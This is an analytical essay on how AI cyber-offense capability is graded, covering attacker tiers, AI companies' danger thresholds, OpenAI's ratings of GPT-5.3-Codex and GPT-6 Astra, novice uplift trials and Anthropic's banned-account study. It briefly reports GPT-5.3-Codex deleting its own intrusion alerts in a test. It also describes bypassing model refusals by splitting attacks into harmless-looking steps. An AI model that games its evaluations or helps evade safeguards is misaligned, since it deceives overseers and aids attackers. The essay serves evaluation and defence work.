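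State power is much harder to replace. In one of the researchers' examples, a mid-tier criminal group with a HACCA gains skills that only the elite hacking unit of the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, once had. The group would still have no legal protection and no access to a country's communications networks. These limits may matter little against a target the group can reach over the internet, but they matter far more against a system with no internet connection, which attackers may be able to reach only through an insider or a physical device.

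### One system at several levels

On RAND's scale, attackers at each level have all the capacities of the levels below. AI systems' abilities are often less even. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert tasks, but its first version got stuck in the ordinary office network of the Cooling Tower range.

Suppose a tester rates an invented AI system separately on four abilities:

| Ability | Level |
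|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws | OC4 |
| Lateral movement | OC3 |
| Evasion | OC2 |
| Obtaining money and servers | OC1 |

The system rates OC4 on its strongest ability and OC1 on its weakest. Its average is 2.5, which doesn't correspond to any attacker. The steps on the scale are also unequal, since the budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. A point halfway between two levels therefore has no clear meaning.

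The HACCA researchers reason that if a HACCA needs basic competence in every area, it becomes possible only when the slowest-improving ability is good enough. Until then, there may be partial versions, such as an agent that can carry out whole attacks but still needs people to set up its servers.

This rule is right for an AI system that has to do everything itself, but it can badly understate the danger of one that works with people. It puts the invented system at OC1, although a criminal group with its own money and servers could immediately use the system's OC4 ability to find flaws. If the group also knew how to hide its activity, the weakest ability it would need from the system would be lateral movement, at OC3. The system's level therefore depends on what its operator can supply.

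Nevo and colleagues didn't design their scale to grade AI systems, so it has no rule for combining abilities. They advise readers to choose the level closest to the operation they fear and to adjust their defences where the two differ. That works for a company planning its security, because it can add a defence for each difference. But a headline that repeats an AI system's grade leaves out such differences.

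Researchers can disagree even about which level a single ability belongs to. The HACCA researchers list finding and exploiting unknown flaws as an ability of OC4 and above, while Nevo and colleagues rate it 4 out of 5 for OC3. A tester could therefore compare a model with this ability to a crime syndicate or an intelligence agency, depending on which list they use. The experts Nevo and colleagues consulted also agreed much less about the abilities of OC4 and OC5 attackers than about those of the lower three levels, so comparisons with a state rely on the least certain part of the scale.

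## Who is helped and what is attacked in AI companies' danger thresholds

AI companies publish their own danger thresholds in documents called frontier AI frameworks. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards before its release, and sometimes before the company may continue developing it. By contrast, nobody has to act when an AI system reaches one of RAND's levels. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum compared the cyberattack thresholds of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

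Most of the companies' danger thresholds are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. The Forum explains that a company could instead set a limit on the estimated risk, which is closer to what matters but very hard to calculate, or on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger.

### Person, task and target

A threshold can specify who gets help, what task the model makes possible, and what the target is. The table sorts the wording as of February 2026 by these three elements. Companies revise their frameworks, so the table may not match their current rules. It omits Microsoft's lowest level, which is for models that can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack.

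| Threshold | Person helped | Task | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking | Finding new, high-value flaws and automating their exploitation | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Sophisticated destructive attacks, for example with secret flaws, complex malware or hard-to-detect intrusions | Not specified |
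| Google DeepMind | Not specified | High-impact attacks that add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not specified |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Not specified | Automated end-to-end compromise | A corporate-scale network protected by best practice |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Not specified | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical secret flaws before defenders fix them | Popular software that follows best practice |
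| Meta, Cyber 3 | Not specified | Fraud and scams that cause widespread economic damage | Individuals or companies |
| Microsoft, Medium | Low-skilled | Simple phishing and social engineering | Not specified |
| Microsoft, High | Low-to-medium skilled | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Includes critical infrastructure |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled | Finding and exploiting major flaws | Not specified |
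| Microsoft, Critical (alternative) | Expert and well-resourced | New and effective attack strategies | Hardened targets |
| OpenAI, High | Not specified | Removing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | "Reasonably hardened" for whole attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not specified | Developing exploits for secret flaws without human intervention | Many hardened, critical real-world systems |
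| OpenAI, Critical (alternative) | Not specified | Devising and carrying out new kinds of attack, given only a general goal | Hardened targets |

In their danger thresholds, only Amazon and Microsoft specify who is helped. Every company except Google DeepMind mentions finding unknown flaws, but the companies rarely mention other attack phases. None mentions lateral movement or exfiltration, although an end-to-end attack would usually include both, and only Anthropic mentions avoiding detection. Attacker tiers appear even less, and the closest is Microsoft's well-resourced expert.

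These differences in wording could lead companies to treat the same model differently. Suppose a model lets a beginner steal the architecture firm's tender documents through publicly known flaws that the firm hasn't patched. The model doesn't reach Amazon's threshold, because the flaws aren't new, or Meta's Cyber 1, because the firm is badly protected. It does more than Microsoft's Medium level describes, but a quiet theft is hardly the "highly disruptive or destructive" attack that its High level requires. The model might reach OpenAI's High level if it made such thefts much more common, since OpenAI's wording covers removing any bottleneck to scaling attacks.

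### "Significant" uplift and "hardened" targets

Several thresholds require uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum acknowledges that "significant" is ambiguous, so each developer has to judge how much uplift is too much, which makes the results hard to compare between companies. The Forum also finds little agreement on best practice in security, which makes "hardened" almost as vague.

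Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline. Amazon measures uplift against other publicly available research and tools. This baseline rises as free models improve, so a new model could stay below the threshold even though it makes attackers more dangerous than they were two years ago. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) avoids this problem by tracking only dangers that people could not bring about with existing tools, such as those of 2021. But a fixed baseline attributes to a new model some help that attackers can already get elsewhere.

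The Forum suggests testing whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at five tasks: planning attacks, finding secret flaws, writing complex malware, gaining more powerful permissions, and attacking a hardened target without human help. It recommends combining several kinds of evidence but says it is still unclear which combination shows that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI had to decide twice in 2026 whether a model had reached one.

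### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High threshold

OpenAI sets its thresholds with "severe harm" in mind, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level needs safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time: GPT-5.3-Codex, its programming model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that past cyberattacks that caused severe harm had all required three skills. OpenAI had a test for each, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

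| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced flaws | Professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles | Same score | Same score |
| Consistency | 34 real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| End-to-end attack | 15 cyber-range scenarios | 8 passed | 12 passed |

GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough for OpenAI to rate it as High. If the consistency scores are averages over three attempts at each of the 34 flaws, the two models differ by about three successes in 102 attempts. The range results add little evidence of consistency, because a model needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass a scenario.

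The tests also didn't match the wording of the threshold. The High level refers to whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, but OpenAI acknowledges that its range did not represent a hardened target. GPT-5.3-Codex failed the scenario in which it had to evade software that detects intruders. In an early run it found a key that let it delete the alerts it had set off, but it failed once OpenAI removed this unintended shortcut. It also solved none of the complete attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench.

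OpenAI called passing its three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It treated the model as High because it could not rule this out. This was a sensible precaution, since wrongly treating the model as High would mostly have caused some inconvenience for legitimate users. But it means that the February "High" rating reflected OpenAI's uncertainty as much as the model's ability.

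### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI later used the same reasoning about GPT-6 Astra, with different consequences. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, but did not halt all development. This is compatible with the framework only if the new controls counted as the Critical standard that the framework requires.

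On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold. Meeting either of the two Critical conditions in the table is enough. OpenAI did not say which one it relied on, but its summary closely follows the condition about secret flaws. It said Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without anyone directing it along the way. OpenAI's Amelia Glaese gave almost the same description in a briefing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

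The main evidence comes from two experiments in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system kernel, along with ordinary research tools, and told it to break into each. They supervised the model for safety but weren't allowed to give it ideas.

Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the operating system. In the office intrusion, the browser attack would help with initial access and the operating-system attack with privilege escalation. Neither experiment tested whether Astra could move through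 a network or stay hidden.

The experiments are strong evidence that Astra could develop exploits for unknown flaws almost without human help. They are weaker evidence that it could do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", because they involved only two pieces of software. Irregular's tests of Astra for OpenAI add some breadth. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that one flaw was in a widely used open-source database and could let an attacker run commands on the server.

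But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI described the browser and operating system it tested as hardened. Whether Astra met the threshold therefore depends partly on how much protection "hardened" implies, and the Forum found little agreement on that question. OpenAI's reading is reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are among the best-protected software that most people use.

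Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits, but the score is less useful because OpenAI suspects that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

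Irregular's results by type of skill show what the Critical label leaves out.

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 100% |
| Simulated network attacks | 86% | 100% |
| Evasion | 53% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | None | 9 of 10 |

Between February and September, OpenAI's rating rose from High to Critical while the evasion score stayed at 52%. Irregular may have changed some of the tasks, so the comparison is approximate. Still, a company that relies on its security team to notice intruders would learn more from the evasion score than from the rating.

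Astra's average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench is evidence that it meets the other Critical condition, which concerns whole attacks. AISI's later test on the Zero Energy range also supports this, though nobody was watching for intruders in that network. OpenAI didn't need to decide whether Astra met this condition, because meeting one condition was enough.

### After the designation

OpenAI released Astra in September because it judged that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. These included stronger refusals, automatic monitoring that can stop a task, and limits on who could use the model for advanced cyber work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, had objected that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance is required, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The Astra decision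 illustrates this problem, because the threshold required strong safeguards but left OpenAI to decide when they were strong enough.

OpenAI was also changing its rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework for new legal requirements and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* too. But the two Critical conditions in September's system card had almost the same wording as in April 2025, so OpenAI did not lower or raise the threshold to fit Astra.

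Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so more capable successors to GPT-6.1 Astra would get the same rating. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI also gave it to a specialised model that had helped develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Once a model is rated Critical, the remaining decisions depend on safeguards and on the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release. OpenAI held back Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

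### Novices or skilled groups

The Forum observes that most frameworks focus on models helping low-skilled attackers and generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, even though these may be able to do the greatest harm. The twelve thresholds it lists only partly support this observation. Four specify who is helped, and one of those, Microsoft's Critical level, includes experts. The other eight would apply to a state's use of a model as much as to a beginner's.

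There are good reasons to worry about novices. The Forum suggests that skilled groups may gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms. There are also far more potential novices, and many small gains could together overwhelm defenders. Safeguards probably also work better against novices, because a beginner whom a model refuses to help may have no alternative, while an intelligence service can adapt a model or build its own.

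The argument from norms is weak. The Forum's own examples of catastrophic attacks include NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military. The size of the harm also matters. If each successful attack by a novice cost its victims $1 million, 100,000 such attacks would cause $100 billion in damage, which is still below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A state could come much closer with a single attack on a power grid or a financial system.

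Skilled groups can also make the best use of the ability that companies' thresholds mention most often, which is creating exploits for secret flaws. A novice who gets such an exploit still has to choose a target, stay hidden and find something worth stealing. An intelligence service already has people for all of that, so it can use the exploit at once. The NCSC expected the gains from secret flaws to go to skilled attackers for a similar reason.

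The case for including skilled groups in thresholds meant to prevent severe harm is therefore stronger than the case for leaving them out. OpenAI's analysis of who might misuse its models already includes them. In February, it focused on long, coordinated campaigns and explicitly set aside opportunistic crime such as phishing and simple ransomware. For Astra, it assessed both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations, with scenarios such as a break-in to international financial systems costing billions of dollars.

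The type of attacker a company plans for also affects which safeguards it needs. Identity checks may stop an anonymous beginner, but a capable group could take over the account of a customer who has already passed them. OpenAI includes such takeovers among the threats it prepares for.

### Why no threshold is a skill label

The skill levels mentioned in the twelve thresholds describe the person the AI helps, as in Amazon's reference to an undergraduate's understanding. None of the thresholds is simply "expert-level hacking". OpenAI also used skill levels in its tests, sorting its capture-the-flag puzzles into high school, collegiate and professional levels.

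The companies don't explain why they avoid skill labels, but OpenAI's February decision suggests one reason. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex scored the same on professional-level puzzles, and OpenAI saw a difference only in the other two tests, so a threshold based on the puzzles would not have distinguished the models. Such a threshold would also have become useless quickly. The trade publication TechInformed reports that scores on capture-the-flag tests rose from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within a few months, and by September OpenAI had retired its puzzles because they were too easy.

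OpenAI uses a career stage as a threshold for a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. A model is rated High in that category if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This label is informative because OpenAI knows who the model would help, what work it would do and how productive those researchers were without it. With hacking, OpenAI knows neither the attacker nor the target, so the threshold has to specify at least one of them, or the task.

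## RAND's trial of AI help for novices and technical users

Some AI companies' danger thresholds depend on how much a model helps people with limited skill. The NCSC tried to forecast this help in 2024, and an uplift trial can measure it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on an AISI-commissioned trial that RAND ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

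RAND gave a randomly chosen half of the 157 participants access to AI chatbots, while the other half worked without AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work on the challenges, which formed three end-to-end attack chains and covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. The challenges didn't cover social engineering, the phase in which the NCSC had expected novices to gain most.

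RAND sorted participants into skill tiers and compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The trial covered attackers below expert level, so even the technical tier is well below the ten experienced professionals at OC3 on RAND's scale.

### An uncertain gain

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in completion of the easiest chain with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
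| Speed with AI, among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

The differences in completion and speed were generally not statistically significant, meaning that differences of this size could plausibly arise by chance even if AI had no effect.

An invented example shows how uncertain a gain of 18 percentage points can be. Suppose that half of the participants were novices, so about 39 novices had AI and 39 didn't, and that 12 completed the easiest chain without AI and 19 with it. The 18-point gain reflects only seven more completions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a gain, a trial would need about 226 novices, 113 in each group, which is more than the total number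 of participants in RAND's trial.

The evidence for a difference between the tiers is even weaker. Novices gained 13 points more than technical participants, but with groups of this size, the margin of error on that difference would be about 30 points either way. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain for novices may be an example of skill-levelling, in which AI helps the least skilled people most, but they rightly call the evidence limited.

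The lack of a statistically significant difference also doesn't show that AI was useless. Even with a 2025 chatbot and eight hours, almost nobody in the AI group finished the harder chains. Almost nobody in the other group did either, so completion rates don't show whether the AI group got further before failing.

Novices gained most on the first questions in the chains, a gain that Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. AI gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, but didn't help them equally on every task. A count of completed attacks misses most of this gain. It could still matter to the architecture firm, because someone who would have given up after half an hour may now spend the whole evening trying to get in. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

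### Comparing only the people who finished

The speed figures cover only people who completed a challenge, and AI can change who those people are. Suppose ten novices work without AI and two finish, in three and five hours. Ten equally skilled novices work with AI. Their best two also take three and five hours, but two weaker novices, who would have failed without AI, finish in seven and eight hours. AI slowed nobody and helped two more people finish, but the average time among finishers rises from 4 hours to 5.75, which could be misread as AI slowing people down.

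AI can also falsely appear to speed people up. If it leads slower participants down so many wrong paths that they never finish, the average completion time includes only the faster ones.

In RAND's trial, novices completed the easiest chain more often with AI, so the AI group's finishers may have included weaker novices. If so, the 2.2 figure could understate how much AI sped up those who would have finished anyway. A fairer comparison would include everyone, such as the share of each group that had finished after two, four and eight hours.

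### Who runs into refusals

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those, about 16 people, needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the help an ordinary customer gets, whereas AISI often tests models with their safeguards disabled. An attacker using an open-weight model without safeguards might have gained more.

Refusals depend partly on the person asking. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied students who had an AI assistant in a hacking competition and found that 91% of the problems with safeguards occurred in the chats of those with little experience using AI. One participant simply asked for a target's social security number.

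In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues divided eight attack tasks into harmless-looking steps and tested ten models on them. A "script kiddie" is a low-skilled attacker who relies on other people's programs. The models rarely refused a step, even when they recognised the danger in a separate test. But experts had checked that the steps were feasible, and a beginner who can't divide up an attack as well may meet more refusals. Safeguards that rely on refusal probably hinder novices more than skilled attackers.

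### The same challenges, given to an agent

In a second study, run by April 2026, RAND tested Anthropic's agent Claude Code on the trial's challenges, using the models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved them in under an hour each, including those that had defeated almost everyone in the trial. The researchers intervened only when a process hung. RAND concludes that people without any security expertise can now solve these challenges if they can install Claude Code.

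No novices took part in this second study, so RAND inferred its conclusion from how little the researchers had to do. This is reasonable, but a beginner may not recognise a hung process or know what to do about it. RAND acknowledges that some people will find even the installation daunting, but expects this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help.

The agent's recorded times may also be slightly too short. RAND saw one model use progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Unless testers restore the target between attempts, the second result doesn't show what the model could do from the beginning. Outside a test, a company that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may likewise leave the next attacker's agent with much less to do.

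Nobody tried to detect or stop the attacks in RAND's challenges, so the study isn't evidence that novices could get past a security team. RAND does expect novices to be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". It also points out that defenders can use AI, which a test of attacks alone doesn't measure.

### Advice and delegation

RAND's two studies tested different ways of using AI. In the trial, people asked a chatbot for advice, so they had to describe the problem, understand the answer, carry it out, notice when something went wrong and describe what happened. The other study tested delegation, in which a person gives an agent the goal and the agent does the rest.

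Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. An agent based on that model completes the attack in about 60% of its attempts (0.95 to the tenth power). If a novice instead asks the model for advice, and carries out correct advice properly 80% of the time, the chance of success falls to 76% for each step and about 6% for the whole attack. The 60% and 6% figures assume that the steps are independent and that nobody gets a second try, but they illustrate how a model can be dangerous as an agent even if it is almost useless as an adviser.

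RAND's findings that chatbots didn't give people a clear advantage and that an agent solved everything can therefore both be true. However, RAND used newer models in the second study as well as delegating the work to an agent, and the results don't separate the effects of these two changes. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that the best models could do would have grown about 2.4 times in the six months between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6.

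Tang and colleagues come closer to separating the two. They held a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and got a chat assistant with a choice of three Anthropic models. The researchers also gave the challenges to four agents, testing each agent with the same three models. The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours for less than $100, which would have placed it second in the competition.

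This is good evidence that delegation matters even when the model stays the same. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, each with its own budget, and more than half of the competitors weren't in the study. The model also mattered a great deal, since the best agent's score fell from 4,900 to 1,100 with the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5.

The chat logs show why the people did worse. Before the competition, many participants expected to work through problems with the AI, but most often they pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, they typically ran it and reported the output within 23 seconds, and they almost never rejected one. The person who wrote the challenges thought such participants had become little more than a connection between the AI and the computer. They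 were already delegating the work to the AI, but passing commands and output back and forth themselves made the process slow and unreliable.

Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes the hacking competition at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco. Sixteen teams solved every challenge in 2026, although the challenges weren't much easier than in 2025, when only the winning team came close. The top ten teams in 2026 had fully automated the process.

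Someone who delegates hacking to an AI still has to choose a sensible goal. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports tests of agents based on three 2025 models, using ten challenges modelled on real flaws. The agents did well when given a specific task, but did worse, and cost more, with less direction. A novice can't give much direction, which would limit what he gains. But this limit may not last, since the Astra models succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy range when given only an objective.

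### Does AI narrow the gap between weak and strong hackers?

*Script Kiddie Uplift* has the clearest evidence that AI helps beginners. Besides testing models, Che and colleagues ran an experiment in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at the eight tasks, which cover five ATT&CK tactics. Attempts that used AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those that relied only on the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

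This is consistent with RAND's trial. Che and colleagues counted steps, so people could improve their results without finishing an attack, whereas RAND's headline result measured only whether they completed the whole attack. AI can therefore help beginners with parts of an attack but still rarely get them to finish it.

Che and colleagues also compared the groups on each of the eight tasks and combined the results. They estimated a 59% chance that a random participant with AI would do better than a random one without, where 50% would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%, so this analysis doesn't rule out that AI had no effect, perhaps because there were only eight tasks.

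The weaker participants gained most. Among people who did tasks both with and without AI-generated code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the best performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly partly through bad luck tend to do better next time, with or without help. All 38 participants were novices, so the result shows that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger beginners, not that it brought beginners closer to professionals.

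In biology, the levelling effect can go further. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and on some tasks they also outperformed experts. The tasks were done on a computer, as hacking is, but didn't require getting past a defended network.

Tang and colleagues' competition suggests that skill in using AI can replace some security knowledge. Among participants with little security knowledge, 91% of those with a lot of AI experience solved several challenges, while 85% of those with little AI experience solved one or none. But the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI. The "AI experts" had therefore practiced hacking too, so the result can't show that skill with AI is enough on its own. The participants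 with the highest scores had both kinds of expertise.

Results from a much larger competition seem to show the opposite. The training company Hack The Box held NeuroGrid in November 2025, with 36 challenges over three days. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. The summary of the results in the title of IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) is only half right.

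| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human-only teams | AI teams' speed, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

AI sped up elite teams more than weaker ones, but it gave weaker teams a larger increase in the number of challenges they solved. For an attacker who couldn't otherwise break in, being able to solve more challenges matters more than speed.

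Both columns are hard to interpret. Strong teams already solve many challenges, which limits how much they can improve. A team that solves 60% can solve at most 1.67 times as many, however good its AI is. The speed column counts only teams that solved a challenge, so it has the same problem as RAND's comparison of finishers. Accounts of the overall speed also conflict. The report puts AI teams 43% ahead, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were slightly slower on average. Hack The Box's press release says lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

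Teams also chose whether to compete with agents, and those able to set one up may have been stronger to begin with. Hack The Box ranked teams by their results in the competition, not by their earlier experience, so a beginner whose agent did very well would count as "elite". The company also sells cybersecurity training, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that people need more skill to benefit from AI. Still, its figures for solved challenges fit the other evidence that weaker hackers gain most.

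AI could still widen the gap if strong hackers are more likely to use it. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* observes that the people who brought AI help to Hack The Box's 2026 competition for company security teams were those who needed it least. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had accounts for AI agents, compared with 16 of the next 75.

The agents may not be why those teams did well. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* warns against crediting the agents for the teams' results, and agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of all correct answers. That figure could understate the use of AI, because people could also use it from their own accounts. Still, it would take much better evidence to show that agents, rather than existing skill, put these teams at the top.

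### What an attacker's tier still predicts

Attacker tiers are based on the assumption that what people can do depends largely on their own skill. That used to be a good assumption for novices. RAND points out that a script kiddie couldn't exploit even a publicly known flaw without a program prepared by someone more skilled. An AI agent can now write and run that program, so knowing that an attacker is a novice is much less useful for predicting whether he can break into an unpatched, unmonitored system.

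Attacker tiers are still informative when targets are better defended. Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* notes that AI-generated attacks often use known flaws, which require less precision than unknown ones. The most capable groups find unknown flaws themselves or buy information about them. GPT-6 Astra can also find unknown flaws, so the difference between tiers may come to depend less on skill than on access to the strongest models without their safeguards.

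A user's skill can still improve a strong agent's results. According to Help Net Security, AISI thinks the models might have done better on Zero Energy with a person steering them. If so, an expert with an agent remains more dangerous than a novice with the same agent, even if both can now break into the architecture firm.

A forecast based on attacker tiers therefore has to specify the tool and the target. "Novices can't complete a difficult attack" was a fair description of RAND's participants with 2025 chatbots, but it was out of date before RAND published the trial in May 2026. A new trial could give novices and technical users the same model, some as a chatbot and some as an agent, and have them attack a network with active defenders. The trial would separate the effect of delegating work to an agent from the effect of using a better model, and test whether a novice's agent can avoid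 detection.

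## Anthropic's map of 832 banned accounts

RAND's trial studied volunteers attacking practice systems, but AI companies also have records of people who wanted to break into real ones. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity. They sorted each account's activity by ATT&CK technique and gave the account a risk score. Neither the number of techniques an attacker used nor the attacker's skill predicted the score well, although both are commonly assumed to indicate how dangerous an attacker is.

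If the finding is right, an attacker can be active in many phases and still be harmless, and a tier based on skill can miss a dangerous attacker. But the finding depends on how accurate the score is.

### From account records to techniques

Anthropic's automated safeguards and its investigators found the accounts between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic chose these 832 from the larger number it banned for hacking in that year because it knew enough about their activities to analyse them. For each account, it summarised the activity and matched the techniques in the summary to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in the catalogue at the time.

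There are 16.7 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so an observation is apparently one technique used by one account, however many times the account used it. If so, someone who asked one question about lateral movement would look the same in the data as someone who had Claude move through a company's network for a week.

The mapping also can't always separate preparing an attack from carrying it out. More than half of the accounts used Claude for collecting data from a victim's machine, which is a late phase of an intrusion. But someone who asks for a program that steals files may not have a victim yet, and the summary could still record the technique the program would use.

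### Adding up concern

The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and has three components.

| Component | Maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, intelligence about the attacker, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and whether the attacker used it through a chat window, a programming interface or an agent |
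| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences |

Security risk formulas usually multiply such components, because an attack does no harm if the attacker lacks capability or there is no victim. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Suppose an attacker with obvious intent gets Claude to write working malware, and Anthropic finds no sign that he has used it. His account might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. The total is 60, where multiplying would give zero, so the account still gets an investigator's attention.

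Adding makes sense for a company that wants to catch attackers early. The resulting score measures how concerned Anthropic should be about a case, but as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A weak correlation with the score is therefore a weak correlation with concern, not with damage.

### Much preparation, little lateral movement

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
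|---|---|
| Evasion, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or tampering with defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most attackers wanted help building tools and making them harder to detect. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which made up 0.7% of all observations. Like Google's records of attempted misuse, these figures show what attackers asked for, so the 84.4% who sought help with evasion did not necessarily avoid detection.

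The figure for lateral movement may be low because Claude was bad at it, because attackers preferred their usual tools once they were inside a network, or because many attackers never got that far. The NCSC's 2024 forecast of little or no uplift in this phase fits the first explanation, but the data can't distinguish it from the others.

The 54 accounts had a mean risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. Evasion, by contrast, was about equally common among the riskiest and least risky accounts, because nearly all users sought it.

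A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but the scoring may have produced part of it. Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities that "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If this means that the formula gives extra points for lateral movement, the higher mean is partly a result of how Anthropic chose to score accounts. It could also just mean that these activities tend to occur in high-scoring accounts. Even then, someone who moves through a network has usually already broken into it, and so is likely to get more points for impact.

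### What a correlation of 0.27 means

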